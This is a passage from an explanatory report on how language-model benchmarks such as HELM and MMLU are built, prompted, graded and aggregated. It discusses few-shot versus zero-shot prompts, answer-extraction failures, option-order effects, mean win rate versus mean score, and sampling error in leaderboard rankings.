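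The contrast sets also suggest that the automatic perturbations were too easy. Superficial changes to film reviews lowered GLM's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points, but it fell from 95.6% to 86.9% when people edited the reviews to reverse their meaning. MMLU has no contrast set, so a strong robustness score on it is evidence that a model handles misspellings, but weak evidence that it responds correctly when a changed word should alter its answer.

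#### Accuracy and bias

The most accurate models were not the least biased. Models with better fairness scores tended to show worse gender bias in the text they generated, with an average correlation above 0.5, so the fairness score was a misleading stand-in for bias.

The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), one of HELM's targeted scenarios, asks questions about people from different social groups. Some questions don't give enough information to answer, so the right choice is "unknown". Text-davinci-002 had 89.5% accuracy on the whole test, and the next two most accurate models had 48.4% and 44.9%. On the questions without enough information, these three were the only models whose errors matched common social prejudices. This is a reason not to assume that accuracy removes bias, but three models are too few to establish that accuracy makes bias worse.

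Toxicity followed a different pattern from bias. T0++, a model from the BigScience research project, ranked as the most toxic but was among the three with the least gender bias. The original GPT-3 showed roughly the opposite. But all the models rarely produced toxic output in ordinary tasks. The highest rate on one set of news summaries was 0.6%, so differences in rank could reflect very few outputs.

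Some of the accuracy metrics were unreliable. Bommasani and colleagues report that people rated the models' news summaries above the reference summaries in the standard datasets. A model could therefore lose points for writing a better summary, because the automatic metrics scored closeness to those references.

### What HELM Lite removed

HELM Classic, the original leaderboard, was slow and expensive to run. In *HELM Lite*, the announcement of its smaller successor, Liang and colleagues explain the main cuts:

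| Removed from HELM Classic | Reason or expected effect |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Many newer models did not expose probabilities through their interfaces |
| Perturbations for robustness and fairness | The scores correlated well with accuracy |
| Two of the three runs with different solved examples | Less computation, though individual results vary more |
| Prediction of long texts | It needs probabilities, and is awkward to compute |
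| Information retrieval | It was very expensive to run |

Six of HELM Lite's nine question sets came from HELM Classic, including MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems. HELM Lite dropped summarization, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, and the cuts made room for tests of medicine, law and translation.

Calibration was probably the greatest loss because, unlike robustness, it did not track accuracy, so accuracy scores can't replace it. CRFM had little choice but to drop it, since an outsider cannot compute this form of calibration without the model's probabilities. Commercial developers' decisions about what to disclose limited what an independent evaluation could measure.

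The case for removing the perturbations is more debatable. They multiplied the number of requests, and the strong correlation means that they rarely changed the overall results. But that correlation came from the models of 2022, and a leaderboard without perturbations can't show whether it still holds. When CRFM launched HELM, Bommasani and colleagues argued that measuring several qualities was worthwhile partly because it could reveal exceptions. One such exception was the story questions on which one model lost nearly half its accuracy, and HELM Lite would show only the higher score.

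Running each test once is easier to defend for the overall ranking than for a single result. Lucky and unlucky choices of examples may partly cancel out over nine question sets, and the HELM Lite team hoped the combined results would remain stable. This averaging doesn't apply to MMLU alone, so a small difference between two models there may be due to the choice of examples.

### HELM Capabilities and the meaning of "holistic"

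CRFM replaced HELM Lite as its main general leaderboard with HELM Capabilities in March 2025. The team named five abilities and picked one existing test for each. It looked for recent, well-made tests on which the best models still had room to improve:

| Ability | Test | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | Answers harder questions in the style of MMLU |
| Reasoning | GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions |
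| Following instructions | IFEval | Meets requirements that a program can check, such as a word count |
| Dialogue | WildBench | Responds to requests from real users |
| Mathematics | Omni-MATH | Solves olympiad-level problems |

This selection started from abilities, whereas the 2022 selection started from the tasks people might give a model. It suits a comparison of strong models, which can't be ranked by a test they all pass. But it measures each ability with a single test, so any flaw in GPQA also affects the reasoning score.

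The 2022 HELM paper defined "holistic" evaluation by three features: broad coverage with acknowledged gaps, several metrics, and the same conditions for every model. HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities still test every model under the same conditions, but they have no separate scores for bias, toxicity or calibration, so the main leaderboard, at least, no longer meets the requirement for several metrics.

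CRFM responded by dividing the work among leaderboards. It announced HELM Lite as a test of capabilities only, and said it would build new benchmarks on the same software for each of safety, instruction following, dialogue, and modalities beyond text. It then released HELM Safety, and later covered instruction following and dialogue in HELM Capabilities. CRFM still lists metrics for efficiency, bias and toxicity among the software's features, so other researchers can use them in their own tests.

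This answer is reasonable for safety. HELM Classic looked for toxic text in news summaries, where it rarely occurred, and a leaderboard with tests designed for safety can examine risks that ordinary tasks seldom reveal. But the division gives up measuring every quality on the same tasks, which Liang and colleagues considered essential in 2022 because it made trade-offs visible and kept the other qualities from becoming secondary to accuracy. They had criticized earlier benchmarks for moving toxicity to separate datasets.

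Separate leaderboards can still show that one model is more capable and another safer, but not whether a model becomes less fair or less reliable on the task where it scored well. HELM Safety does not bring back the measurement of calibration either. After 2023, "holistic" described the leaderboards as a group better than it described any one of them, and a top position on HELM Capabilities reflects only capability.

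### Maintenance mode and the last leaderboards

Since HELM entered maintenance mode in June 2026, volunteers have maintained the software as their time allows. Under Stanford CRFM's policy, they add no new features, but the code and the existing tables remain public.

The volunteers still accept bug fixes and code that adds support for notable new models and tests. A researcher can therefore run HELM on a model released after June 2026, but the result will not appear on an official leaderboard. The software may gradually stop working for some models, because it depends on outside services that their developers can change or shut down. Old scores may then remain on display even though nobody can repeat the tests.

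HELM Arabic, from December 2025, is one of the last HELM leaderboards. It uses seven Arabic tests, including a human translation of MMLU. According to Stanford CRFM (2025), the models it evaluates include OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek v3.1, Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

CRFM considered thinking modes as well as release dates when it chose models. In a thinking mode, a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. CRFM switched this mode off where it could and left out models that always use it. GPT-5.1's result on HELM Arabic is therefore for the model without extended reasoning, and some of the strongest reasoning models of 2025 could not be included.

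## Prompts, zero-shot testing and the grading of answers

MMLU was usually run five-shot, meaning that each prompt included five solved examples. HELM Classic and HELM Lite did the same, and in 2024 Mai and Liang gave every model on HELM MMLU the same five examples per subject. HELM Arabic was zero-shot, with no solved examples, as are most tests of current models.

### From five solved examples to none

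Solved examples gave base models a pattern to continue. In 2022 the HELM team varied the number of examples from 0 to 16. Models clearly improved between zero and one example on almost every task, and some got nothing right without one. Adding more examples did not consistently help. One solved question teaches a model very little law or anatomy, so most of the improvement probably came from showing the model what form the answer should take.

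The choice of examples usually mattered less. The HELM team tried three sets, and for 24 of 28 models the median gap between the best and worst set was under 3 percentage points. The gap was sometimes much larger, as when the original GPT-3 scored 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 out of 1 with the three sets on a test of answering questions from a Wikipedia passage.

Instruction tuning made few-shot examples less necessary, since a tuned model can follow a request to answer, but testers were slow to drop them. According to Lambert's *Lecture 12*, a 2026 lecture on model evaluation, the team that trained the open model Tülu 3 in mid-2024 still used a mix of zero-shot and few-shot tests. By early 2025, zero-shot prompts were standard for models of this kind.

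OpenAI explains the change in *simple evals*, its small public harness. The harness uses zero-shot prompts with chain of thought and plain instructions, which OpenAI considers closer to how people use its models. OpenAI regards few-shot prompts, and prompts that assign the model a role such as expert programmer, as leftovers from the testing of base models. OpenAI stopped adding new models and results to the harness in July 2025, when the highest MMLU score listed was 93.3%, from the reasoning model o3.

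Stanford CRFM made the same change to HELM in March 2025, using zero-shot chain of thought for MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the two multiple-choice tests on HELM Capabilities. MMLU-Pro had no official prompt for this, so the team borrowed GPQA's. HELM Arabic was also zero-shot, but for a different reason. Stanford CRFM wanted to make the tasks harder, and all the models were instruction-tuned and could manage without examples.

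HELM Arabic also switched thinking modes off, so zero-shot testing does not always come with extended reasoning. The number of examples and the use of reasoning are separate choices, and testers have combined them in several ways:

| Test | Solved examples | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU on HELM Lite and HELM MMLU | Five | No |
| Mathematics on HELM Lite | Up to five | Yes |
| MMLU in simple evals | None | Yes |
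| MMLU-Pro and GPQA on HELM Capabilities | None | Yes |
| HELM Arabic | None | Thinking mode off |

The amount of reasoning is now a setting too. OpenAI lists MMLU scores of 84.9%, 85.9% and 86.9% for its small reasoning model o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, and GPQA scores of 67.6%, 74.9% and 77.2%. Extra reasoning helped much more on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, than on MMLU, where many questions only require recall. An o3-mini score is therefore ambiguous without the effort level, especially on GPQA.

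Reasoning models also complicate the choice of temperature. HELM's multiple-choice tests traditionally set it to zero, but Lambert notes that reasoning models need a higher temperature to do their best. Their answers then vary from one run to the next. In tests during development of Olmo 3, another open model, the standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of questions, since GPQA has only 448 and chance variations cancel out better over MMLU's 14,000. For MMLU, this noise is small compared with the effects of prompts and grading.

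### The same question in two prompts

The anatomy question about the body's ability to maintain its normal state shows how the protocols differ. In the original five-shot format, the prompt looks like this, with one simple invented example in place of the first of MMLU's own:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy.

Which organ pumps blood around the body?
A. Liver
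B. Heart
C. Kidney
D. Spleen
Answer: B

[four more solved questions in the same form]

Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?
A. Anabolism
B. Catabolism
C. Tolerance
D. Homeostasis
Answer:
```

Here only the pattern shows that a letter should follow. A zero-shot prompt with chain of thought has to state the request in words. Its wording varies between harnesses, but a typical version would be:

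```
Solve the following multiple choice problem. Reason step by step, then
finish with "The correct answer is" and the letter of your choice.

Which of the following terms describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state?
A. Anabolism
B. Catabolism
C. Tolerance
D. Homeostasis
```

The grader only has to check the next token after the five-shot prompt, but after the zero-shot prompt the model may write several paragraphs that mention all four options, and the grader has to find the model's final choice. A model can also reason correctly and still lose the mark because it ignored the instruction about the last sentence.

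Small errors in assembling a prompt can make a question unanswerable. A bug in the first version of HELM Arabic left out the passages that some questions in two of its tests referred to. Stanford CRFM reports that fixing the bug changed some scores slightly.

### Three ways to grade an answer

MMLU's original code compares the probabilities of the four option letters and ignores every other token. Suppose that after the anatomy prompt, a model gives "The" a probability of 0.50, the correct answer D 0.20, and the other three letters less than 0.20 each. The model would begin a sentence with "The" if it generated text freely, but the code marks it correct because D is the most probable letter. This method requires no generated text and gives the same result each time, but ignoring other tokens can help a model that would not have produced a usable answer by itself.

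Another method scores the text of each option. The software calculates how probable the model finds "homeostasis" as a continuation, does the same for the other options, and chooses the highest. An option often has several tokens, so the software multiplies their probabilities, or equivalently adds their logarithms:

log P(option) = Σ log P(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Every additional token lowers an option's summed log-probability, which puts long options at a disadvantage. One correction is to divide the sum by the number of tokens. Another is to divide the option's probability by its probability without the question, so that common words do not score higher merely because they are common. In a hypothetical case, "tolerance" is a single token with probability 0.10, while "homeostasis" is three tokens with probabilities 0.06, 0.90 and 0.95. Without the question, "tolerance" has a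 probability of 0.02 and "homeostasis" 0.0001.

| Scoring rule | Tolerance | Homeostasis | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole option | 0.10 | 0.051 | Tolerance |
| Average log probability per token | −2.30 | −0.99 | Homeostasis |
| Probability relative to the option without the question | 5 | 513 | Homeostasis |

The model and its probabilities are the same in all three rows, but its answer is counted as wrong under the first rule and right under the others.

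The third method lets the model write an answer and then extracts the letter from the text. In the simplest version, the software compares the first token with the answer key, so a model that starts with "The" gets no credit. With chain of thought, the software searches the completed text for a phrase such as "The correct answer is D".

Reading generated text has become the standard method for instruction-tuned models, partly because, as Mai and Liang note, many newer commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities. It is also closest to ordinary use, since people usually see only the text a model writes. Probability scoring remains common for base models, which may not yet produce answers in a clean format.

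### How much the grading method matters

In 2022, the HELM team compared grading methods on six models. In the joint method, the prompt lists all the options and the model selects a letter. In the separate method, the software sends one request per option and compares the probabilities of the options' texts, so the options never appear together in a prompt. The calibrated separate method also corrects for how probable each option is without the question.

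For five of the six models, the calibrated separate method gave the highest accuracy on MMLU and the joint method the lowest. Anthropic's model had the opposite preference and did best with the joint method. The team gives these figures for OpenBookQA, the set of elementary science questions, where the same pattern occurred:

| Method | Meta's OPT | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 30.9% | 69.6% |
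| Separate | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separate, calibrated | 58.6% | 55.8% |

OPT scored only slightly above the 25% chance level when it had to choose a letter, although it clearly had some of the relevant knowledge. Matching an answer to its letter is a separate skill, and many large models were bad at it in 2022. Instruction tuning may explain why Anthropic's model differed, but one example is not enough to establish this.

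The best method also depended on the test. All six models did best with the plain separate method on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. OPT scored 79.1% with that method and 30.2% with the joint method. This makes sense because base models learn to judge how well a text continues.

A public dispute about MMLU scores followed in 2023. The company Hugging Face ran a leaderboard for open models using EleutherAI's harness, and users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the code. Meta had adapted MMLU's original code, which compares the four letters. The EleutherAI harness, in its version from January 2023, compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the text of the option. Hugging Face then ran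 eight models through both, and through HELM, which read a generated letter. These are the results for five of them:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

All three harnesses used five-shot prompts and the same MMLU questions, but LLaMA 65B scored about 15 points lower on the EleutherAI harness than on the other two, and Falcon 40B moved from third to first among these five models.

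The weakest models gained from the EleutherAI method. GPT-NeoX scored near chance when it had to pick a letter and did better when the software scored whole answers. Testing by letter may have understated what it had learned, as it apparently did for OPT. Correct options may also sometimes read more naturally than wrong ones, in which case part of the gain had little to do with the question.

The prompts also differed, which makes the cause a little less certain. The EleutherAI harness omitted the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices" before the options. HELM put "Question:" before each question, which the original code did not do. Despite this difference, the two produced nearly the same scores for the LLaMA models, so scoring whole answers is the more likely cause of the large gap. EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the harness to match the original method, and Hugging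 Face began rerunning its leaderboard.

### Correct answers in the wrong format

When a benchmark grades generated text, a model can know the answer and still be marked wrong. On HELM Lite, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, which Liang and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 Turbo following instructions less closely. GPT-4 Turbo had the best result of any model on the medical exam questions, so its lower overall rank is weak evidence that it knew less.

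Chat models tend to be wordy. To prevent this on tasks with free-text answers, the HELM Lite team wrapped the prompts for GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2 in instructions to work out the pattern from the examples, stressing that the format was critical. This helped, but some correct answers were still marked wrong because of their format. The team defends the penalty by arguing that format matters when another program has to use the output.

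That defense suits a test of models as software components but is less convincing for MMLU, which is meant to measure knowledge. A doctor who writes "homeostasis" instead of "D" has made a clerical error, and a test that counts it as ignorance of anatomy measures the wrong thing. Mai and Liang were more accommodating on HELM MMLU and added "Answer with only a single letter" for Claude 3. For Claude 2, they had to rearrange the prompt completely because Anthropic's interface rejected text that wasn't formatted as a conversation.

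Chain-of-thought prompting creates more ways for answer extraction to fail. Under GPQA's official prompt, the model must write "The correct answer is (insert answer here)", and the official rule extracts the answer from that sentence. When Stanford CRFM ran GPQA for HELM Capabilities, models put the sentence in bold, wrapped it in mathematical typesetting commands, or added the text of the option after the letter. The official rule missed many of these answers, so the team widened it. OpenAI also adjusted its extraction rule for GPQA.

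If the software uses a wider rule that accepts any capital letter near the end of the text, it may pick up an option that the model mentioned only to reject it. Tülu 3's developers addressed the problem in their MMLU prompt, which states the required closing sentence both before and after the question. Lambert cites a survey in which formatting mismatches reduced a model's score from 60% to almost zero, and observes that a prompt can lower a score much more easily than it can raise one.

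Recent models have not outgrown this problem. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK AI Security Institute, includes results for three models from late 2025 on a sample of 200 MMLU questions. The prompts asked for a letter without reasoning:

| Model | Zero-shot | Five-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 0% |

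Gemini 3 Pro talked through each problem instead of giving the letter, and the grader marked every answer wrong. Random guessing would have got about a quarter of the questions right, so a score of zero can only reflect the format. The model's runs also timed out after a little over 100 questions. When the software does not ask for reasoning, it also stops each answer after 16 tokens by default, which is too few to explain first and then choose a letter.

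Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 18.5 points from the solved examples, far more than chance would explain in a sample of this size, while GPT-5.1 gained nothing. The examples probably helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the format, as they had helped base models in 2022. A reader who took the table as a ranking of knowledge would badly misjudge two of the three models. Inspect Evals recommends the five-shot version for base models only.

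### Reordered options and changed wording

A model that can answer a question should choose the correct option wherever it appears in the list. Researchers test this by moving the option texts to different letters and updating the answer key. *The Order Effect* (2025), for example, shuffles the four options in all 14,042 MMLU test questions and keeps five solved examples in the prompt.

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) report in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* that every model they tested became less accurate after they shuffled the answer choices, though some lost more than others. This suggests that MMLU's original order helps the models. If a model merely preferred the letter A, shuffling would move some correct answers to A and others away from it, and the gains and losses would tend to cancel.

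Reordering the answer options may lower a model's accuracy for at least two reasons. Some questions depend on the order of their options. For example, one of MMLU's solved anatomy examples has "None of the above" as its last option, which would make little sense if it came first. Models may also have seen the questions in training with the correct answer at its original letter. The fall in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which explanation applies.

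Gupta and colleagues propose that leaderboards take account of the questions a model gets right by luck. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With one ordering of the answer choices, it scores 70%, because a quarter of its random picks are right. If the grader gives credit only when the model is right in two independent orderings, one in sixteen of the remaining questions earns credit, and the score falls to 62.5%. This is closer to the share the model can reliably answer, but the second ordering doubles the number of requests.

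The order of the answer options can also change which model appears better. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, changed details such as this order or the method of selecting an answer, and some models moved by up to eight places in the ranking. Models with almost equal scores can change places easily, but a buyer who relied on the ranking alone could still have chosen a different model because of a detail unrelated to quality.

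These 2024 experiments came before reasoning models such as o3, and their results may not apply to such models. A model that works out an answer before it picks a letter should depend less on the order of the options. The late 2025 results on format give some reason for caution, because they show that a more capable model can still be sensitive to how a tester asks the question.

Changing the wording around a question can affect scores more than changing the options. When the HELM team tried different instructions and labels in 2022, no single wording was best for every model. One version gave Anthropic's model 67.3% on the questions about Wikipedia passages but reduced the score of BLOOM, the multilingual model, from about 60% to 8.5%. GLM did best on all four tasks in the experiment with a prompt that introduced it as an expert AI assistant, a kind of role-playing that OpenAI later dropped.

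### One prompt for all models or the best prompt for each

Giving every model the same prompt seems fair because they all face the same task. It also takes little work, and other people can repeat the test. The HELM Lite team deliberately used generic prompts instead of tailoring them to each model and task.

The OpenBookQA results show the weakness of this argument. Anthropic's model leads OPT by 38.7 points with the joint method but trails it by 2.8 with the calibrated separate method. Both comparisons treat the models identically, yet the choice of method determines which model leads. If each model uses its highest-scoring method, Anthropic's model leads by 11.0 points, which is probably the most useful figure for someone who is free to adapt the prompt.

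Choosing the best prompt for each model brings other problems. A developer knows its own model and may spend weeks on its prompt, but has little reason to do the same for a rival's. Trying many prompts also inflates the best score by chance. A model whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points on a sample of 200 questions. If a tester tried 20 equally good prompts and the results varied independently, the best would score around 5 points too high on average. The actual inflation would be smaller because the prompts share the same questions, but it would still favor the model whose tester tried the most prompts. Testers can avoid this by choosing their prompts on MMLU's validation questions, but readers can rarely check whether they did.

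A ranking of models by knowledge should hold constant everything that could help a model find the answer, including the questions, the number of solved examples and the allowance for reasoning, but be flexible about how the model expresses that answer. An extra sentence asking Claude 3 for a single letter does little harm to the comparison because it doesn't help the model with anatomy. HELM Capabilities followed a similar principle by using one prompt for all models and accepting several forms of the closing sentence.

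Testers could also report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro's zero would then be recorded as a failure to produce a letter, which matters to someone building software around the model but not to someone who wants to know whether it understands medicine. Leaving unreadable answers out of the score could inflate it, because a model may produce them most often on the questions it is least able to answer. Readers can count such failures in HELM's published prompts and completions, but not from a single percentage in a developer's announcement.

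## How many scores become one ranking

HELM's software scores each model separately on each scenario. To publish a ranking, HELM's developers have to combine these scores into one number per model. Liang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that HELM's full result is a table of scenarios and metrics, which doesn't produce a single ranking because different models do well on different parts of it. They considered single numbers reductive but useful for making decisions.

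### Mean win rate

HELM Classic and HELM Lite combined scores by mean win rate, the average share of the other models that a model beats on a scenario:

mean win rate = (1 / S) × Σ (models beaten on scenario s) / (M − 1)

Here S is the number of scenarios and M is the number of models. Suppose models A and B meet on three scenarios and A wins two of them. A then leads by 2/3 to 1/3. Now add models C and D. On the first two scenarios the order is A, B, C, D, and on the third it is B, C, D, A:

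| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 | 7/9 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| D | 0/3 | 0/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

A stays at 2/3 and B rises to 7/9, so B now leads. Neither model's scores have changed, and A still beats B on two of the three scenarios. B gains because it narrowly beats C and D on every scenario.

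This happened on HELM Classic, where Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) analyzed the results of 37 models in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*. The top two, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and Cohere's largest model, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a smaller Cohere model. Perlitz and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because developers often release one model in several sizes. The smaller versions tend to have the same strengths as the largest one but score a little lower, like C and D in the example. A developer could exploit this by submitting many slightly worse copies of its own model.

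Missing results can also distort a mean win rate, because HELM averaged only the scenarios for which a model had a score. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three scenarios averages 0.6. If its third result is missing, it averages 0.9 and ranks above a model with 0.8 on all three.

### The change to a mean score

When Liang and colleagues launched HELM Lite in 2023, they ranked models by mean win rate because averaging the scores would have mixed different kinds of measurement. HELM Lite scored multiple-choice questions by accuracy but translations by their overlap with a reference translation, and a point on one scale is not obviously equivalent to a point on the other. Counting wins avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models on each scenario. Liang and colleagues knew that a mean win rate depends on which models are compared and means little by itself.

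Stanford CRFM switched from mean win rate to mean score for HELM Capabilities in March 2025, explaining that a model's win rate depends on which other models are included and that small variations in scores can reverse ranks and so change win rates a lot. For example, suppose HELM Lite included only five models, and they scored between 80.0% and 80.4% on one of its nine question sets. The best would beat the other four and the worst would beat none, so a gap of 0.4 points in accuracy would become a gap of 11 points in mean win rate. In a mean of the nine accuracies, it would be a gap of 0.04 points.

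A plain mean counts a point the same on every test. On HELM Capabilities, four of the five scores are the share of tasks done correctly, so their units are at least similar. The fifth test, WildBench, covers dialogue, and language models rate each response from 1 to 10. Stanford CRFM rescales these ratings so that 1 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1. An average rating of 7 therefore counts as 0.67, the same as solving 67% of the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. There is no evidence that these two achievements are equally difficult or useful.

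A plain mean also gives more influence to tests on which the models' scores are more spread out. HELM Long Context, a leaderboard from September 2025 for tasks with very long inputs, is a clear example. It averages five tests equally, but their scores have very different ranges:

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest possible effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from one passage | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.064 |
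| Questions that combine several passages | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Multiple-choice questions about a novel | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.050 |
| Summary of a novel | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.013 |
| Finding one of several similar texts | 0.099 | 0.256 | 0.031 |

The summarization test barely affects the ranking, because its metric measures overlap with a reference summary and all the models score low on it. Meta's Llama 4 Scout had the best summarization score but came eighth overall. A mean win rate would have given summarization as much influence as the other tests, but it would also have magnified differences that may be due to chance, since each test had only 100 inputs. The mean score is the better choice for HELM Capabilities, where the scales are more alike, but it also implicitly gives some tests more weight than others.

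### Sampling error

Even a score on a single test is uncertain, because the test contains only some of the questions that its authors could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool. The standard error then estimates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on the whole pool. For questions marked right or wrong, it is

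standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. In about 95% of samples, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the value for the whole pool.

| Test | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MMLU | 14,042 | 90% | 0.25 points | ±0.5 points |
| A typical HELM sample | 1,000 | 80% | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
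| The five MMLU subjects on HELM Lite | 514 | 80% | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| One of MMLU's smallest subjects | 100 | 80% | 4.0 points | ±7.8 points |

Halving the error in a score takes four times as many questions. HELM Lite and HELM Capabilities use at most 1,000 inputs per scenario to save money, so a score on one scenario is much less precise than a score on the full MMLU.

People usually read an MMLU score as evidence of what a model knows in general, so this sampling error matters unless they care only about these exact 14,042 questions. It is also a minimum, because MMLU's questions are not really a random sample, and the formula leaves out any bias in how they were collected, the effects of prompts, and wrong answer keys.

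The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for these clusters, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.44 points to 1.34. Averaging a model's scores on Global MMLU over all 42 languages would raise the same problem, because translations of the same question are not independent.

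A model's answers can also vary from run to run. Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging the results, which reduces the error from this variation but not the error from the choice of questions. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero just to reduce this variation. A model that would answer a question correctly 60% of the time may then answer it correctly every time, so the score no longer reflects how the model performs in ordinary use.

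### Comparing two models on the same questions

A comparison is more precise when both models answer the same questions. Suppose model A gets 80% on 1,000 questions and model B gets 78%, with their answers divided like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 750 | 50 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 |

An analyst who has only the two percentages must combine their standard errors, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.26² + 1.31²) = 1.8 points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1.6 to 5.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

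The paired method that Miller recommends instead uses the difference on each question. This difference is 1 where only A is right, −1 where only B is right, and 0 on the 920 questions where the models are both right or both wrong. The standard error of the average difference is 0.9 points, and the interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7, so the same 2-point lead is now statistically significant. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, and the paired method removes this shared effect. It reduces the standard error more when the models tend to get the same questions wrong.

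A paired test needs each model's result on every question, which HELM publishes but developers often do not. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such tests, notes that evaluators have largely reported scores without error bars. But Meta gave confidence intervals for Llama 3, and Epoch AI lists lower and upper bounds for each model on its composite index. Published error bars may still be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40 to 60% too small.

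Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example in which a test needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference. That figure contains an arithmetic error, and the example's assumed variances and correlation give about 730. But the example also assumes that the tester scores each answer by its probability. Marking single answers right or wrong adds noise, so 1,000 is still a sensible minimum, and some comparisons will need more.

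Comparing many models on a leaderboard also makes false positives more likely. The 22 models on the first version of HELM Capabilities form 231 pairs. If all the models were equally good, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would find a "significant" difference in about 12 of those pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired test so that one calculation can check for any differences within a group of models.

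### The March 2025 standings

Stanford CRFM's first ranking on HELM Capabilities had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash narrowly ahead of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Rank | Model | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.679 |
| 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.674 |
| 3 | DeepSeek v3 | 0.665 |
| 4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.657 |
| 5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.653 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.642 |
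| 7 | GPT-4o | 0.634 |
| 8 | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.618 |
| 9 (tie) | Palmyra-X-004 | 0.609 |
| 9 (tie) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.609 |

The sample sizes show whether the lead of 0.005, or half a point, means anything. MMLU-Pro, WildBench and Omni-MATH had 1,000 inputs each, GPQA had 448 and IFEval had 541. As a rough estimate, suppose that each model scored about 67% on every test. The standard errors are then 1.5 points for the three larger tests, 2.2 for GPQA and 2.0 for IFEval. The standard error of a mean of five independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, divided by five:

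√(1.5² + 2.2² + 2.0² + 1.5² + 1.5²) / 5 ≈ 0.8 points

This gives a standard error of about 1.1 points for the difference between two models without pairing, so a lead of half a point is well within chance. Pairing the models' results question by question would reduce the error, but those results would need a correlation of about 0.95 to make the lead significant. The correlations in Miller's illustrations range from 0.37 to 0.64. The estimate probably overstates the error on WildBench a little, since ratings vary less than right-or-wrong marks. It also leaves out mistakes by the language models that grade WildBench and Omni-MATH.

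Larger gaps in the ranking are still informative. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the two models tied for ninth by 7 points, about six times the standard error. A fair summary of the table is that Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were tied at the top, with DeepSeek v3 too close to separate from them.

The best model also depended on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Palmyra-X-004 on IFEval, and DeepSeek v3 on WildBench. Gemini 2.0 Flash led overall mainly because it scored high on Omni-MATH. By September 2025, OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1 was at the top of the leaderboard.

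Two leaderboards can also rank models differently on the same test. Stanford CRFM compared its HELM results on MMLU-Pro with those on the test's own leaderboard and found large differences. DeepSeek v3 scored 68.8% on HELM and 75.9% on the other leaderboard, while GPT-4o scored 71.2% and 74.7%, so GPT-4o led on HELM and DeepSeek v3 led on the other. DeepSeek v3's 7-point difference is too large to come from HELM sampling only 1,000 questions, and differences in procedure are a more likely cause.

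### How the choice of scenarios affects the ranking

A ranking is unreliable if a different set of tests would produce a different winner, however many questions are asked. To examine this, Perlitz and colleagues simulated 1,000 other versions of HELM Classic. For each one, they drew 16 scenarios at random from the benchmark's 16 core scenarios, allowing repeats, so a simulated version might include MMLU twice and leave out a summarization test. They then checked how often the results changed.

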